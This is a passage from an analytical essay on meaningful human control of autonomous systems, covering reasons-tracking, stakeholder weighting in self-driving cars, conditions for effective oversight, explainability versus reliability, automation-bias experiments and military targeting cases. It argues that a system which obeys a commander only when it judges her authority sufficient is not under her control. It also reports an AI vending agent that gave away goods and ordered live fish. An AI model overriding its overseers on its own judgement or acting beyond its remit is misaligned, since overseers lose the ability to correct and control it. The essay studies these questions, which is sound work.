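The problem is broader than the conclusion suggests. On almost any moral theory, a child in the road gives the driver, the designer and the legislator a reason to want the car to stop. When it stops, nobody can tell from its behaviour whose reason it followed. Agent-relative reasons would help answer this only where people's reasons favoured different actions.

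Veluwenkamp describes three ways forward:

- Deny that all reasons are agent-neutral. This would commit the account to rejecting many moral theories, including versions of consequentialism that many non-philosophers accept.
- Return to motivating reasons, which belong to particular people by definition. The account would then need some other support, since theories of individual responsibility would no longer provide it.
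- Give up the second premise. The tracking condition would require only that the system respond to the right reasons and facts, and the tracing condition alone would determine who is responsible.

He finds the last option the most plausible, and it fits the drone on the hill road well. The child's presence is a reason for the drone to turn back, whoever is in charge. The commander is responsible because she meets the tracing condition. But the tracking condition then no longer mentions a controller, so it is less clear why meeting it should count as control.

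### When reasons do not settle the choice

People who agree on which reasons matter may still find that those reasons do not determine which action to take. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination, which occurs when the reasons for two options establish neither that one is better nor that the two are equally good. He uses Joseph Raz's example of someone who must choose irrevocably between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career has to be better, but it would be strange to say that they are exactly equal in value and that the person might as well toss a coin.

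Underdetermination arises when even a careful comparison of the options does not rank them. The lack of a unit of measurement is not enough to cause this. Nobody can measure justice in units, yet a policy of rejecting immigrants because of their names is plainly less just than one with fair and unbiased quotas.

One of Kozlovski's cases is an operation that prolongs life but causes severe pain. Suppose a hospital's software has to advise an eighty-year-old woman. With the operation, she would probably live for four years, in pain much of the time. Without it, she would have about one year, nearly free of pain. If the two options were exactly equal, an extra month of life should make the operation the better choice, but it still wouldn't be clearly better. More precise forecasts wouldn't settle the matter either, because the doubt is about how to weigh a longer life against the pain.

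Two programs can track a patient's reasons equally well and still give her opposite advice. One might recommend the operation while the other recommends against it. Both would advise against surgery if it gave her only two extra weeks, and both would advise in favour if doctors could treat the pain, so each changes its advice whenever the reasons become decisive. The tracking condition can exclude bad recommendations, but it can't select among acceptable ones. If every hospital in a country bought the first program, thousands of patients would receive the same advice on a question that their reasons don't settle, and perhaps nobody would have decided that they should.

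Kozlovski argues that existing versions of the tracking condition do not solve this problem. Restricting a system to normative reasons does not help, because these are often the reasons that fail to rank the options. A moral operational design domain removes some considerations, but the rest may conflict in the same way. The proximity scale could settle every conflict if it gave each reason a precise weight, but Kozlovski doubts that such weights exist. He imagines software that calculates the best response to a mutiny by soldiers with unpaid wages and poor living conditions. Their commander might negotiate with them or punish them, and must weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski thinks it would be absurd to assign numbers to these considerations and add them up.

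This criticism is partly unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, whose example rules give priority to distal reasons without weighing anything. But those rules would not help the patient, because her wish to live longer is no more distal than her wish to avoid pain.

Underdetermination also makes a system's choices harder to explain. In another of Kozlovski's examples, meal-planning software recommends a banana instead of a pear and gives the banana's creaminess as its reason. Creaminess is a reason to choose the banana, but this does not explain why it should matter more than the pear's sweetness. This gap is serious if software recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another. A doctor might be able to show that the recommendation did not rest on a bad reason, such as the patient's race, and Kozlovski thinks this may be enough to judge whether she is to blame. She still could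 not explain to the other patient why he was not chosen. She may also stop questioning recommendations if she can always see a respectable case for them.

He sketches three possible responses and leaves their development to future research. Designers could build systems that detect underdetermined choices and pass them to a person, build in a method for resolving such choices, or look for forms of meaningful human control that depend less on reasons. He thinks the third approach might work for the tracing condition in some systems, but probably not for tracking.

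One way to resolve such choices is precisification, which means adopting one of several legitimate ways of making "better" precise. The hospital could fix how many months in pain are worth one month without it, and the software could then calculate an answer. But somebody has to choose that rate and be able to defend it. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks a person facing such a choice can instead create a new reason for one option by committing herself to it. If the patient commits herself to living long enough to see her granddaughter finish school, she may then have most reason to have the operation.

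The software should therefore leave this choice to the patient. She should decide because it is her life, not because she is a better judge than the software, since even a perfect judge would find no further reason that settled the matter. Human control would therefore still have a purpose if machines improved. But the software must be able to recognise when reasons don't settle a choice, which itself takes evaluative agency or a good imitation of it. And if such choices are as common as Kozlovski believes, software that passes all of them to people may not be very useful.

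### Who has standing to decide?

The patient has an obvious claim to decide, but on the road several parties have claims on the same car. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) acknowledges that control could lie with the government, regulators, manufacturers and the driver, but it examines only drivers, in a simulator.

One way to handle disagreement is to give each person's reasons a weight. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, tried this in a simulation. An automated car comes up behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h, on an otherwise empty road whose markings forbid overtaking. The policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane and the driver wants to save time. The cyclist wants the car neither to pass too close nor to follow for too long. The researchers scored four manoeuvres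 from 0 to 1 for each person and combined the results:

score = B × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃)

Each F is one person's average score over the manoeuvre, and each w is the weight of that person's reasons. The weights add up to 1. B is a balance factor that is highest when the weights are equal and falls to zero if any weight is zero.

With equal weights, overtaking with only a small gap scored best and staying behind the cyclist scored worst, but different weights changed the ranking. The result also depends heavily on how the researchers defined the scores. The driver's and the cyclist's scores keep falling the longer the car follows, whereas the policymaker's score is still about 0.8 when the car is a metre over the line. The balance factor cannot protect the cyclist once someone has chosen the weights, because it multiplies every manoeuvre's score by the same number. It only discourages people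 from choosing very unequal weights, and the formula does not specify who should choose them.

Another approach is to ask experts. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 12 academics and 6 people from industry, partly about a similar case with a passenger hurrying to a meeting. The experts consistently put safety first and were willing to bend traffic rules in some circumstances. The researchers adopt Veluwenkamp's view that the system should track normative reasons, but interviews show what people believe those reasons are, and experts can be mistaken too. They also chose participants for their knowledge of automated vehicles, so nobody represented cyclists, who would bear much of the risk.

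Whether a car may break a rule depends partly on who permits it. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) found in another simulation that a strictly law-abiding car served the policymaker but not the driver or the cyclist, and suggested that a car might temporarily break a rule for their sake. Mecacci and colleagues worry about manufacturers making such decisions. A driver who crosses a solid line to avoid a collision can be asked to justify herself to a judge, but a manufacturer that programs its cars to speed wherever human drivers usually do has in practice changed the law without democratic authority.

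Mecacci and colleagues propose an order of priority instead of weights. For a zebra crossing, they distinguish four levels, which from lowest to highest are pedestrians, drivers and passengers, designers, and the road authority. The system should respond to the lowest level whose reasons are compatible with those of all the levels above it. If a pedestrian is crossing lawfully, the car stops, even if its driver wants to go on. If she stands in the road just to hold up traffic, she loses her priority. The driver may then honk or steer carefully around her, but the car still prevents him from hitting her. Mecacci and colleagues put pedestrians before drivers because pedestrians are more vulnerable, and they acknowledge that this is a normative decision.

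This is more attractive than adding up scores because it gives the first claim to the people most at risk, while public rules limit what anyone may do. But it also lets designers' reasons constrain those of road users, which fits awkwardly with the worry about manufacturers. The tracing condition raises another difficulty, because Mecacci and colleagues want designers to ensure that a system never responds to the reasons of people who lack the knowledge and awareness to be responsible for it. A four-year-old on the crossing lacks both, but the car must stop for her. They need to distinguish people whose interests give the system reasons, such as the child, from people whose decisions direct it.

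The same distinction applies to weapons. The presence of civilians near a target may give everyone a decisive reason not to attack, although the civilians have no control over the weapon. The public can set limits through law, and designers should build those limits into the weapon without adding their own policy. The commander and the operator may still disagree. Suppose the commander has ordered a strike, but the operator sees a figure who may be a child and wants to abort. Under Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's illustrative rules, the commander's plan would prevail because it is more distal, unless a law or another even more distal reason forbade the attack. They accept that other rules could give users more say.

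A better rule for most attacks would let only the commander start an attack but let either the commander or the operator stop it. If the operator is wrong about the figure, the army loses an opportunity, but if the commander is wrong, a child dies. A system that intercepts rockets is again an exception, because stopping it by mistake could be deadly. Who should prevail therefore depends on the consequences of each person's mistakes and who would suffer them, as well as on rank.

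### Human control or good behaviour?

Suppose engineers built a system that always did what the balance of moral reasons supported. The best argument that it would be under human control appeals to why people want control, which is to make what machines do depend on what matters. Mecacci and colleagues think that people can count as controlling a system merely because it is reliably aligned with their moral reasons, even if they are not actively doing anything. A perfect system would achieve this alignment better than direct steering could. It would also respect people's decisions whenever they had a right to make them, so it would drive the gambler to the casino and let a parliament with legitimate authority switch it off. Anyone who wanted more control than this would be asking for the power to make the system act against the balance of reasons.

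The best opposing argument is that depending on reasons is different from depending on people. A system that depended only on reasons would behave the same way if nobody had ever thought about what it should do, and it might continue even if everyone came to disagree with it. Similarly, a king who always ruled justly would not make his country a democracy by doing so, even if he held a referendum whenever justice required one. Mecacci and colleagues accept part of this point, since they still require the tracing condition. But the person who meets that condition might be responsible only for having released the system, as Himmelreich's commander is responsible for sending out the drone, and what she thought afterwards might make no difference.

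The two arguments have different implications when an order is mistaken. Suppose a commander calls off an attack that would have been justified. If the system carries on, it does what the reasons support, but she does not control it. If it stops, that must be because her authority is itself a strong enough reason. But as long as the system assesses how much her authority counts, it obeys her only when it concludes that it should. For her to be in control, at least some of her decisions, before or after launch, must determine what the system does even when they are wrong, so an army that wants this control must accept that the system will sometimes behave worse than it could.

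## Why must the human both understand the system and be able to steer it?

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, say that people must understand how an AI system makes decisions and must have means of intervening that work. Suppose a commander who makes every decision about a weapon presses a key to call off an attack, but someone has mislabelled the keys and this one releases a second missile. The weapon has followed her input, but she is not in control because she did not know what the input would do. An engineer watching the same screen may know which key is which but be unable to intervene without a keyboard.

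### An old pair of conditions

This requirement resembles a view of responsibility that goes back to Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he argued that people deserve praise and blame for what they do voluntarily, and that force and ignorance can both make an action involuntary. If the wind carries a man somewhere, he has not gone there voluntarily. If a man only means to show how a catapult works and it goes off, he has not voluntarily shot anyone. Readers have traditionally taken Aristotle to mean that an action is voluntary if it originates in a person who knows the circumstances. Anton (2016), in *Sculpting Character*, thinks these two criteria have some exceptions, and qualifies the criteria with a third idea from Aristotle, that the action must be up to the person.

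According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that a person is responsible for an action if and only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about it. Applied to autonomous systems, the epistemic condition requires the person in control to know enough about the system and the situation, and the causal condition requires her to be able to change what the system does.

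The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that writers on the epistemic condition often require awareness or true belief rather than knowledge. One reason is that someone who believes she is doing wrong can hardly excuse herself by saying she didn't know for certain. This standard is sensible for blame but too weak for control. A commander who correctly guesses that her drone will turn back for children has a true belief, but she may guess wrong next time.

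Ignorance is also no excuse when it is the person's own fault. *What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean?*, a training card for British defence teams, compares an autonomous system to a police dog. If a well-trained dog behaves out of character because of something unexpected in its surroundings, its handler has done nothing wrong. But if the handler trained it badly, or could easily have predicted what would upset it, the handler may be entirely responsible for its behaviour.

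### Knowing how to steer

Understanding a system and being able to steer it are less separate than they look. Under the definition that the American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave in 1984, A controls B if and only if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants it to be in. A car's normal states include many speeds and directions but not flying, so a driver may control her car even though she can't make it fly.

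Dennett's definition of control is plausible only if "can" includes knowing how. Someone facing a locked safe with a combination dial can open it in one sense, because some sequence of turns would work and she is strong enough to make each turn. But if she does not know the combination, she will open it only by an enormous stroke of luck. If "can" did not include knowing how, a burglar would control the safe as fully as its owner does. Himmelreich's definition, on which a person controls an outcome if there is an order she can give that would bring it about, has the same ambiguity. A new recruit alone in a command post would satisfy it if one of the forty buttons in front of him would launch a drone, even if he did not know which one.

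The training card adopts the philosopher Deane Baker's point that controlling something requires knowing how. If a device's off switch is unlabelled, a user who doesn't know about it is not in control of the device, although a colleague who does know might be. Partial knowledge gives partial control. For example, someone with an unmarked dial might be able to steer left or right but not choose how far. The card calls this "bare control" and describes it as unlikely to be enough for meaningful control.

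Steering usually requires feedback as well. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) used remote control and ballistic trajectories to distinguish control from causation. A gunner causes a shell's flight but cannot correct it after firing. A drone pilot can correct the drone's course, but Dennett pointed out that all her control depends on current information about the effects of each push of the joystick. If her video link freezes, the joystick still moves the drone, but she is causing its movements without controlling them. Similarly, Manheim and Homewood report that in early control theory, the mathematical study of how to regulate machines, controllability relies on a known system and sufficient feedback.

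Some philosophers conclude that knowledge is part of control and not a separate condition for moral responsibility. The Stanford encyclopedia's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* lists Alfred Mele and Neil Levy among them, while Fischer and Ravizza hold the more common view that the two are distinct. Under either view, an army that gives an operator an override must also train her. Without training, she does not yet have control if Mele and Levy are right, and she may have control but not be responsible for how she uses it if Fischer and Ravizza are right.

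### Four people and a pump

Suppose a hospital pump gives a patient a strong painkiller, and software adjusts the dose according to her breathing. One night a sensor slips, so the software no longer detects how slowly she is breathing and keeps raising the dose. Four people are involved with the pump that night.

| Position | Case | Agency the person can exercise over the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Understands and can steer | A nurse sees that the sensor has slipped, realises that the dose is too high, and stops the pump. | Evaluative and operative |
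| Understands only | A pharmacist in another town realises the same thing, but her link to the pump shows readings and accepts no commands. | Evaluative only |
| Can steer only | A porter at the bedside has a stop button but no idea what the dose should be. | Operative only, on someone else's judgement |
| Neither | A clerk clicks "confirm" every hour. He sees only a patient number, and the pump runs whether he clicks or not. | Neither |

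The pharmacist can judge that the dose is wrong and give excellent reasons, but her judgement has no effect on the pump. Giving her a button would not necessarily help. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence a system, such as pressing a broken stop button, or taking any action in a workplace that ignores what the overseer does. An unattractive option can still be real. For example, halting a whole production line for fun would be a bad idea, but it is a real option because the line would stop.

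The porter could do more harm than the pharmacist. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 dose changes are dangerous, and he stops a tenth of all changes at random. On average he will stop one dangerous change and 99 harmless ones, and let nine dangerous ones through. Some of the patients whose treatment he interrupts will be in pain for no reason. He can't do better by paying closer attention, because he doesn't know what to look for.

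The porter's case shows that operative agency, as well as evaluative agency, depends on understanding, because choosing steps towards an aim requires knowledge. The porter wants the patient to be safe and comfortable, but he doesn't know whether stopping the pump would save her or leave her in agony. He can act effectively only if someone gives him a narrower aim, such as pressing the button when a red light comes on. Whoever decided when the light should come on has then done the evaluating.

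The clerk is in the loop in name only. Manheim and Homewood describe systems whose designers include a person as a formality, without enabling or respecting that person's judgement. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the idea of meaningful human control to scientific research, also says that being in the loop does not guarantee influence over a system or understanding of it. In an experiment with a drone that crashed, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. The paper recommends that designers ensure the overseer has both knowledge and causal influence if she is there to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes, but suggests that both may matter less if she is there mainly to improve performance.

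One person may understand the system while another is able to steer it. If the pharmacist phones the porter and tells him to press the button, together they do what the nurse would have done alone. But this works only if the call gets through in time and the porter believes a stranger. It also makes it harder to hold either of them to account, because the porter can say he was only following instructions and the pharmacist that she only gave advice. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility if each meets the conditions for it. For simplicity, their definition leaves out groups whose members meet the conditions only together, though they think others could extend it.

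### Self-control and fitting intentions

The nurse could understand the pump and be able to stop it, and still let the patient die because she is exhausted or because she wants the patient dead. Sterz and colleagues therefore say that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has four things:

- Causal power: she can establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world, such as the system or its effects.
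- Epistemic access: she has sufficient knowledge of her situation, including what the system is doing, what the risks are, how she could intervene and what would happen if she did.
- Self-control: she can decide on any course of action open to her and, if she does, follow through with it.
- Fitting intentions: she intends what her role requires, which in oversight means reducing risks while taking other people's interests into account.

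They base this list on the main purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. People can usually prevent a harm reliably only if some action would prevent it, they know which action, they can take it, and they want to.

They include self-control because a working button and good information are no use to someone who cannot concentrate. Watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, for example, might be so uneventful that any normal person's attention would wander. Lack of sleep, drugs or a seizure can also take away self-control. Acting quickly does not take it away, so an overseer who sees a factory robot about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex still counts as having made a decision. The traditional control condition already covers self-control in a general way, but separating self-control from causal power is useful because the remedies differ. A technician can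 repair a dead button, whereas a bored overseer needs a different job or a shorter shift.

They add fitting intentions because a capable person can misuse the role. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software could understand it perfectly and deliberately override it whenever it ranked people of colour highly. An overseer's intentions may also be unfitting without malice. A personnel manager who has to find the best candidates may neglect a second duty to correct unfair rankings if correcting them means interviewing people who seem less suitable. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may be unable to prevent bad oversight by people with ill intentions, but suggests that making the work more motivating could encourage good ones.

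According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together are enough for moral responsibility. They put their account into a formula:

effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

The formula helps with the earlier case of the callous commander, who doesn't care whether her drone kills children. She has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so she is responsible for the deaths, but she is useless as a safeguard. Sterz and colleagues treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing, and her case is a good reason to separate them. She has meaningful control if that only requires someone to be answerable, but protecting the children requires a commander who cares whether they die.

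Answerability and prevention also require different amounts of power. Sterz and colleagues say they mean self-control in the sense of Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, but their definition is stricter, since the person must be able to choose and carry out any course of action open to her. If Fischer is right about the car with faulty steering, people can sometimes be answerable for an outcome they had no power to prevent. The aim of preventing harm is therefore the strongest reason for the causal condition.

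### How much understanding is enough?

Sterz and colleagues require an overseer to know enough to achieve her objectives, though she may be unsure or even ignorant about parts of her situation. One could ask her to understand how the system works internally, how it will behave, or why it made a particular decision.

An overseer often doesn't need detailed knowledge of a system's inner workings. Most drivers could not explain how a gearbox works. Such knowledge can also be insufficient, since engineers can inspect every number in a machine-learning system without being able to tell what it will do. Manheim and Homewood say that an overseer generally needs to understand the system's inputs and outputs, its components and how they interact, and how it responds to different kinds of change. Instruments can provide some of this knowledge. A speedometer, for example, measures a car's speed more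 accurately than the driver's senses can.

The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that scientists cannot take appropriate responsibility for the workings of AI systems that are opaque to them. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) disagrees, arguing that Koskinen overlooks similarities between the opacity of machines and that of people. The comparison is fair, because the head of a laboratory can answer for a colleague's work without knowing what happens in his brain. But she can also ask him questions, and an opaque system may not be able to answer in a comparable way.

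For steering, predicting what the system will do matters more, since Dennett's controller has to know which input will produce the state she wants. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* says that control over a weapon depends first of all on knowing about it. It describes three ways this awareness can fail: the controller may not understand the weapon, may trust it too much, or may know too little about the place where it is operating. If she has the necessary awareness and controls the context in which the weapon operates, she can predict what it will do.

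An official deciding whether a hospital should buy the pump may need only such predictions. The nurse needs more because she has to correct individual decisions. Even if she knows that the software gets one dose in a hundred wrong, she cannot tell from that figure whether a particular increase is a mistake.

### The demand for explanations

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue that people who make decisions with the help of AI often need an explanation of its recommendations to be responsible for those decisions. They begin by noting that one action can be described in several ways. A woman who flips a light switch may, through freak circumstances, also electrocute her neighbour. She is directly responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution, because she was in no position to know she was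 causing it.

In the main example, a personnel manager called Herbert uses hiring software that a trustworthy organisation has accredited but that is biased against Black women. When it recommends rejecting April, a Black applicant, Herbert rejects her. He knows he is rejecting her, but he has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her, so he is not responsible for the discrimination. His ignorance is not his fault either, since he had good grounds to trust the software. April has suffered discrimination, but there may be nobody she can fairly blame.

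An explanation could help even if the software never used race or gender directly. Suppose the explanation showed that April's college, hobbies and postcode had lowered her ranking. Herbert might notice that the college is historically Black, become suspicious, and check how the software had ranked similar candidates.

In another version of the case, Herbert reads the applications himself and places April among the best three, but the software does not. The software may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which. From this disagreement, Baum and colleagues develop a dilemma:

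1. If Herbert and the software agree, or his own reasons are conclusive, the recommendation is pointless.
2. If they disagree and his reasons are not conclusive, he cannot tell who is right without an explanation, so his choice is arbitrary.
3. Therefore, without an explanation, the software either adds nothing or undermines his responsibility for the decision.

Baum and colleagues want the explanation to give the software's motivating reasons, meaning the information that actually led to its recommendation. They do not assume the software is aware of this information. They also accept that there may be no time for an explanation when a car has to avoid a crash. If self-driving cars were clearly safer than human drivers, it might then be acceptable for nobody to be directly responsible. They do not make this exception for lethal weapons.

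The claim about agreement is too strong. Suppose the only question is whether April belongs on the shortlist, and Herbert and the software each answer such questions correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Both will be right in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). When they agree, they are right about 94% of the time (64 ÷ 68), so Herbert has good reason to be more confident when the software agrees with him, even without an explanation.

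When Herbert and the software disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so his choice is arbitrary, as described in the dilemma. If the software were right 90% of the time, it would be right in about 69% of their disagreements, and he would have a reason to defer to it. Baum and colleagues concede that track records can sometimes help, but reply that the person and the software may have equally good records, and that any record can be hard to establish for a task like hiring.

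### The case for tested reliability

Other philosophers think that a system's reliability is enough to justify accepting its output. Their view, computational reliabilism, extends Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it as the view that a person is justified in accepting a system's output for a task if and only if the system is reliable for that task.

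*Beyond transparency* (2025) argues that users can judge a system's reliability without seeing inside it. They can consider how its developers specified, coded and maintained it, how well it performs on various measures, and how competent the experts behind it are. The paper also argues that transparency can justify the wrong beliefs. Its example is an algorithm that classifies suspects as criminals or non-criminals. Seeing how the algorithm works would justify believing its verdict on a suspect, even though the evidence about its reliability would show that nobody should believe it.

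Medical ethicists have the same dispute. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* contrasts two views. On the Explanation View, clinicians must have access to an explanation of an output. On the Validation View, the system need only have passed established tests of safety and reliability. The paper defends the Explanation View, partly on the grounds that an output cannot by itself establish what a doctor should do. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* denies that a lack of explanations prevents clinicians from being diligent, and compares AI with the practice guidelines clinicians already follow. It also criticizes many arguments for explanations for equating the use of unexplained software with letting the software decide or relying on it alone.

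This complaint also reveals a weakness in the argument about Herbert. If the software classifies a mole as cancerous and a doctor thinks it is harmless, she can order a biopsy without knowing how the software reached its result. Similarly, Herbert could phone April's former employers. Other evidence about the case can therefore serve some of the purposes that Baum and colleagues assign to explanations, although an employer's reference would not show whether the software was biased.

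Reliability also has limits as a guide to when to defer to a system. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that, on the reliabilist view, a doctor should defer to a system that recommends better treatments than she does. But the paper concludes that the theory is not yet enough to resolve conflicts between doctor and system. To apply it, the doctor would need to know how reliable she is in similar cases, and few doctors know this.

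A system that is reliable in one place may also fail in another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the oversight rules in the EU AI Act suit AI agents poorly. It describes an agent that the AI company Anthropic put in charge of a vending machine. The first version lost money, but an improved one did much better in the company's offices. When *The Wall Street Journal* then tried the same system at its headquarters, the agent lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

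*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes a compromise in which people accept the recommendations of a demonstrably reliable system by default, but someone is ready to override it when there is evidence that it is mistaken or operating outside its domain. This gives a reason for human control that does not depend on accountability or dignity. It also clarifies what the nurse has to understand. She doesn't need to know how the software calculates a dose, but she must know that it relies on the breathing sensor, because otherwise she won't see why a slipped sensor matters.

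The compromise suits the pump because doctors can usually find out whether a dose was right. It is less suited to the outputs that Robbins calls evaluative. If he is right that nobody can test how well software evaluates, there can be no track record to justify accepting its evaluations by default. Someone who has to answer for such an evaluation needs reasons she can assess for herself.

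## Can people exercise this control in practice?

Accepting a reliable system's output by default, with someone ready to override it, works only if that person notices when the output is wrong. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how often people do. They use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It causes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong recommendation even though other information in front of them contradicts it. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject advice from a machine they had good reason to trust.

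### The early experiments

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or when their plane passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

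Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. On average, they underestimated the aid's accuracy, believing its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors.

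The group with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the other group. It gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. So if mistakes on those 12 events had been twice as harmful as the others, the group would have been better off without the aid. Similarly, a targeting system could improve an army's average accuracy while making its worst mistakes more likely to go unnoticed.

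In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Having a partner, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction, and telling students that they must check each instruction did not significantly reduce either kind of error. The only remedy that helped was explaining the two kinds of error to them, which reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce errors of omission. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives people something to check and a missing alert does not.

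Students in a simulation have little at stake, but Skitka reports that a companion study with pilots found automation bias in two-person crews as well.

### Civilians, cadets and pathologists

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was correct.

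After receiving AI advice, people with the least background in AI had a 20% probability of changing their answer, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much. But these figures also include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers on five practice questions, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

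Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. The cadets changed their answer in 14% of the rounds in which they received advice, compared with 23% for the civilians. The predicted rate of automation-bias errors was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Cadets also relied more on advice from a source described as extensively tested than on advice from one described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians.

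This is encouraging evidence that some people can oversee machines well, but, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, it does not prove that military training is the reason. They surveyed the cadets in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, before chatbots were in common use. The cadets had also identified 77% of the aeroplanes correctly during practice, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they needed advice less.

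Experts sometimes give up correct judgements too. In the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments. That percentage understates how readily they accepted wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include those where the advice was right. Even so, the AI improved the experts' performance overall.

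People are also less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so takes extra effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that found this among 2,784 people who labelled data with AI assistance.

All these experiments used tasks with known right answers, because researchers can't count errors without them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to examine how people oversee AI in real settings. The experiments are therefore good evidence that automation bias exists, but poor evidence of how often it will occur in a particular army or hospital.

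### Military cases

In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the system's automated tracking and its means of telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles failed. People also made mistakes, and the established practice was to rely on the automated settings, so the operators deferred to the system partly because their organisation had taught them to.

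In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. Kahn and colleagues report that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Teaching operators to distrust their machines might have prevented the Patriot accidents, but it would not have prevented this shootdown.

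The evidence about Gaza is more disputed. Israel has used an AI system called Lavender to help generate targeting recommendations from databases of suspected combatants. Early reports alleged that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had decided to accept. They say this only in a footnote that relies on one later report, so it does not settle the matter. If they are right, the most important human decision was the commanders' choice of that confidence level, made before operators reviewed any names.

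The American war against Iran, which began in February 2026, raises the same question on a larger scale. The US military used the Maven Smart System, software that combines data from many sensors and helps commanders choose targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that after three weeks American forces were striking between 300 and 500 targets a day (quoted in Newsmax's *AI at War*, 2026). A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people work at once and may have prepared some targets long before, so this average doesn't show how long an officer spent on each target.

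An American strike in February hit an elementary school in Iran. Iranian state media said it killed at least 168 children (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Some Democrats in Congress have asked whether AI was partly at fault, but this remains an allegation. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, also covers a competing claim that outdated information compiled by people caused the strike.

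Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that AI was not making lethal decisions. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," he said. The Pentagon and Palantir, the company behind Maven, declined to comment to Newsmax on how the system had performed in the war.

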